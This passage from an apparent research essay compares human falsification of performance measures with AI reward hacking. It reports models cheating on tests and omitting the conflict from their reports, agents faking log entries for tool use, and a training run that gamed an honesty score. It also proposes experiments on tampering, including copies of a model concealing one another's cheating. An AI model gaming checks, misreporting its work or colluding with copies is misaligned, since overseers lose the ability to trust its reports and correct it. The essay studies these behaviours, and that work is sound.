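The speed of AI systems mostly favours tampering. A teacher in Chicago could alter answer sheets only once a year, but a model in training may attempt similar tasks thousands of times. It can stumble on a flaw that few people would find, and training can then preserve the method in every later copy. In the squad model, this spreads the fixed cost of starting to tamper across so many uses that it almost disappears. Speed also helps researchers, who can repeat a suspicious task hundreds of times in a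 day.

Readable logs encourage honesty by making misreporting more likely to be detected. Developers can often read a model's reasoning, or at least a summary of it, whereas no inspector could read what a Phoenix scheduler was thinking when she entered a false date. Ozer and Nti had two AI reviewers examine 467 cheating attempts by five models. The reviewers found the conflict between the test and the specification acknowledged in the reasoning in 97 per cent of the attempts but clearly explained in the final report in only 30 per cent, so a developer who read only the reports would have missed it in most cases.

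But a log is another measurement, and a system can corrupt it. Ozer and Nti cite the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their own work. About 7 per cent of the records contained faked entries for the agents' use of software tools. Logs are therefore most useful if the system can't edit them. It also helps if the system's reward doesn't depend on what its reasoning looks like, because penalties can teach a model to hide its cheating.

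### Objections to the inference

Most of the human cases involve people who got caught, which biases the evidence, although the Chicago and Gujarat studies avoid much of this bias. AI experiments avoid missing undetected cheating when software records every attempt, but they have a different bias. Phan and colleagues planted the opportunities to cheat, and warn that a low score means only that an agent didn't take those particular opportunities. We can't infer from either kind of evidence how often AI systems tamper in ordinary work.

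A deeper objection is that language models don't choose as people do. Ozer and Nti gave models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience. It offers 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Telling a model that it was under pressure made it discount later rewards 2.8 times as steeply in a new conversation, but 12.6 times as steeply if it had already answered the questions once. A stable preference wouldn't depend so much on whether the model had answered before. Ozer and Nti think the models treated the repeated questions as a request for different answers.

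Ozer and Nti's coding results may have a similar explanation. They originally told the models to follow the specification, but also that a task would be accepted when all the tests passed. When they added that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable, none of seven models cheated in 280 attempts. Soviet managers, by contrast, already knew that false reports were forbidden, and repeating the rule would not have made their plans easier to meet. Some of the models' cheating therefore seems to have been a way of resolving unclear instructions, which the squad model doesn't describe.

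The squad model can be useful even if the agent never weighs consequences, because training can select for tampering much as promotion based on crime figures can select for commanders who find lying easy. A penalty that removes the gain from tampering should then make tampering rarer.

According to *Two notions of a goal*, an online essay, people keep learning while they act, but a model whose training has ended does not. A police chief can announce a new penalty and expect officers to take it into account within days. A developer who announces one to a finished model may find, as Ozer and Nti did with DeepSeek and Qwen, that it changes very little. Human evidence about pay and penalties is therefore a better guide to what happens during training than to how a finished model will respond to a warning.

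A third objection is that developers can train a system to be honest, whereas nobody could retrain the hospital managers in Phoenix. The two Claude models in Ozer and Nti's study are good evidence that this is possible for at least some tasks. Everitt and colleagues also describe designs that remove the incentive to tamper. For example, an agent could judge every plan by its present reward function. If that function rewarded only diamonds, the agent would gain nothing by switching on a reward for rocks. Preventing the agent from putting pictures on the camera lens would require a further safeguard, such as basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world instead of on what the camera shows. These designs depend on assumptions that may not hold in practice, and Everitt and colleagues left the work of turning them into practical training methods for later.

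Trained honesty can also fail to extend to some tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate in *CheatBench*, but it still tried to cheat on 62 per cent of the mathematical research tasks. Developers also need to score honesty in order to train it, and that score is another indicator that can be corrupted. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to raise an honesty score by adding excessive disclaimers.

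These objections rule out using the human cases to forecast how often AI systems will tamper. They don't defeat the weaker claim that tampering will become more common during training when it is easier, safer or better rewarded than honest work.

### Predictions that could fail

Researchers could test this claim, and the squad model behind it, by changing one condition at a time.

1. Suppose researchers make the honest solution harder but leave the shortcut unchanged. Tampering should increase if the model has to pass every test, but much less if it earns partial credit for each one. This is because falsification under pay per point, (b − pφ)/k, doesn't depend on c. A similar increase under both kinds of scoring would count against the squad model.

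2. Suppose a more able model faces targets so much harder that it succeeds honestly only as often as its predecessor did. If the two have had the same training in honesty, the more able one should tamper at least as much. A clear fall would refute the prediction.

3. With an accurate detector, tampering should largely stop once the penalty in training is big enough that a detected cheat scores no better than an honest failure. Halving the chance of detection and doubling the penalty should make little difference, unless penalties become too rare for the model to learn from them. If the model kept cheating when it no longer paid, its behaviour would need another explanation.

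4. An audit that developers actually carry out during training should reduce tampering more than one they merely mention in the instructions to a finished model. If the mention worked equally well across many models, AI systems would be more like people in this respect than the present evidence suggests.

5. Researchers could train a model while its scorer is completely out of reach, then give it access. Everitt's reward-maximising agent should tamper once it understands how, even if it has never earned a reward for doing so. Turner's account predicts that most models trained this way would carry on with the task. The researchers would need to use models that hadn't already learned about reward hacking from their reading.

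6. If researchers protect one step of the measurement, some of the tampering should move to another, as it did in Udaipur when health officials began to excuse the absences that the time clocks had recorded. For example, a model that can no longer edit a test should more often write code that recognises it. If tampering at the protected step stopped and didn't increase anywhere else, the comparison with Udaipur would fail.

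7. If copies protect one another, an agent should be less likely to report tampering by another copy of itself than identical tampering by a different model. Researchers could give both agents the same evidence and a private way to contact a human. Equal reporting rates would suggest that sharing the same training doesn't make AI systems better at keeping a secret.
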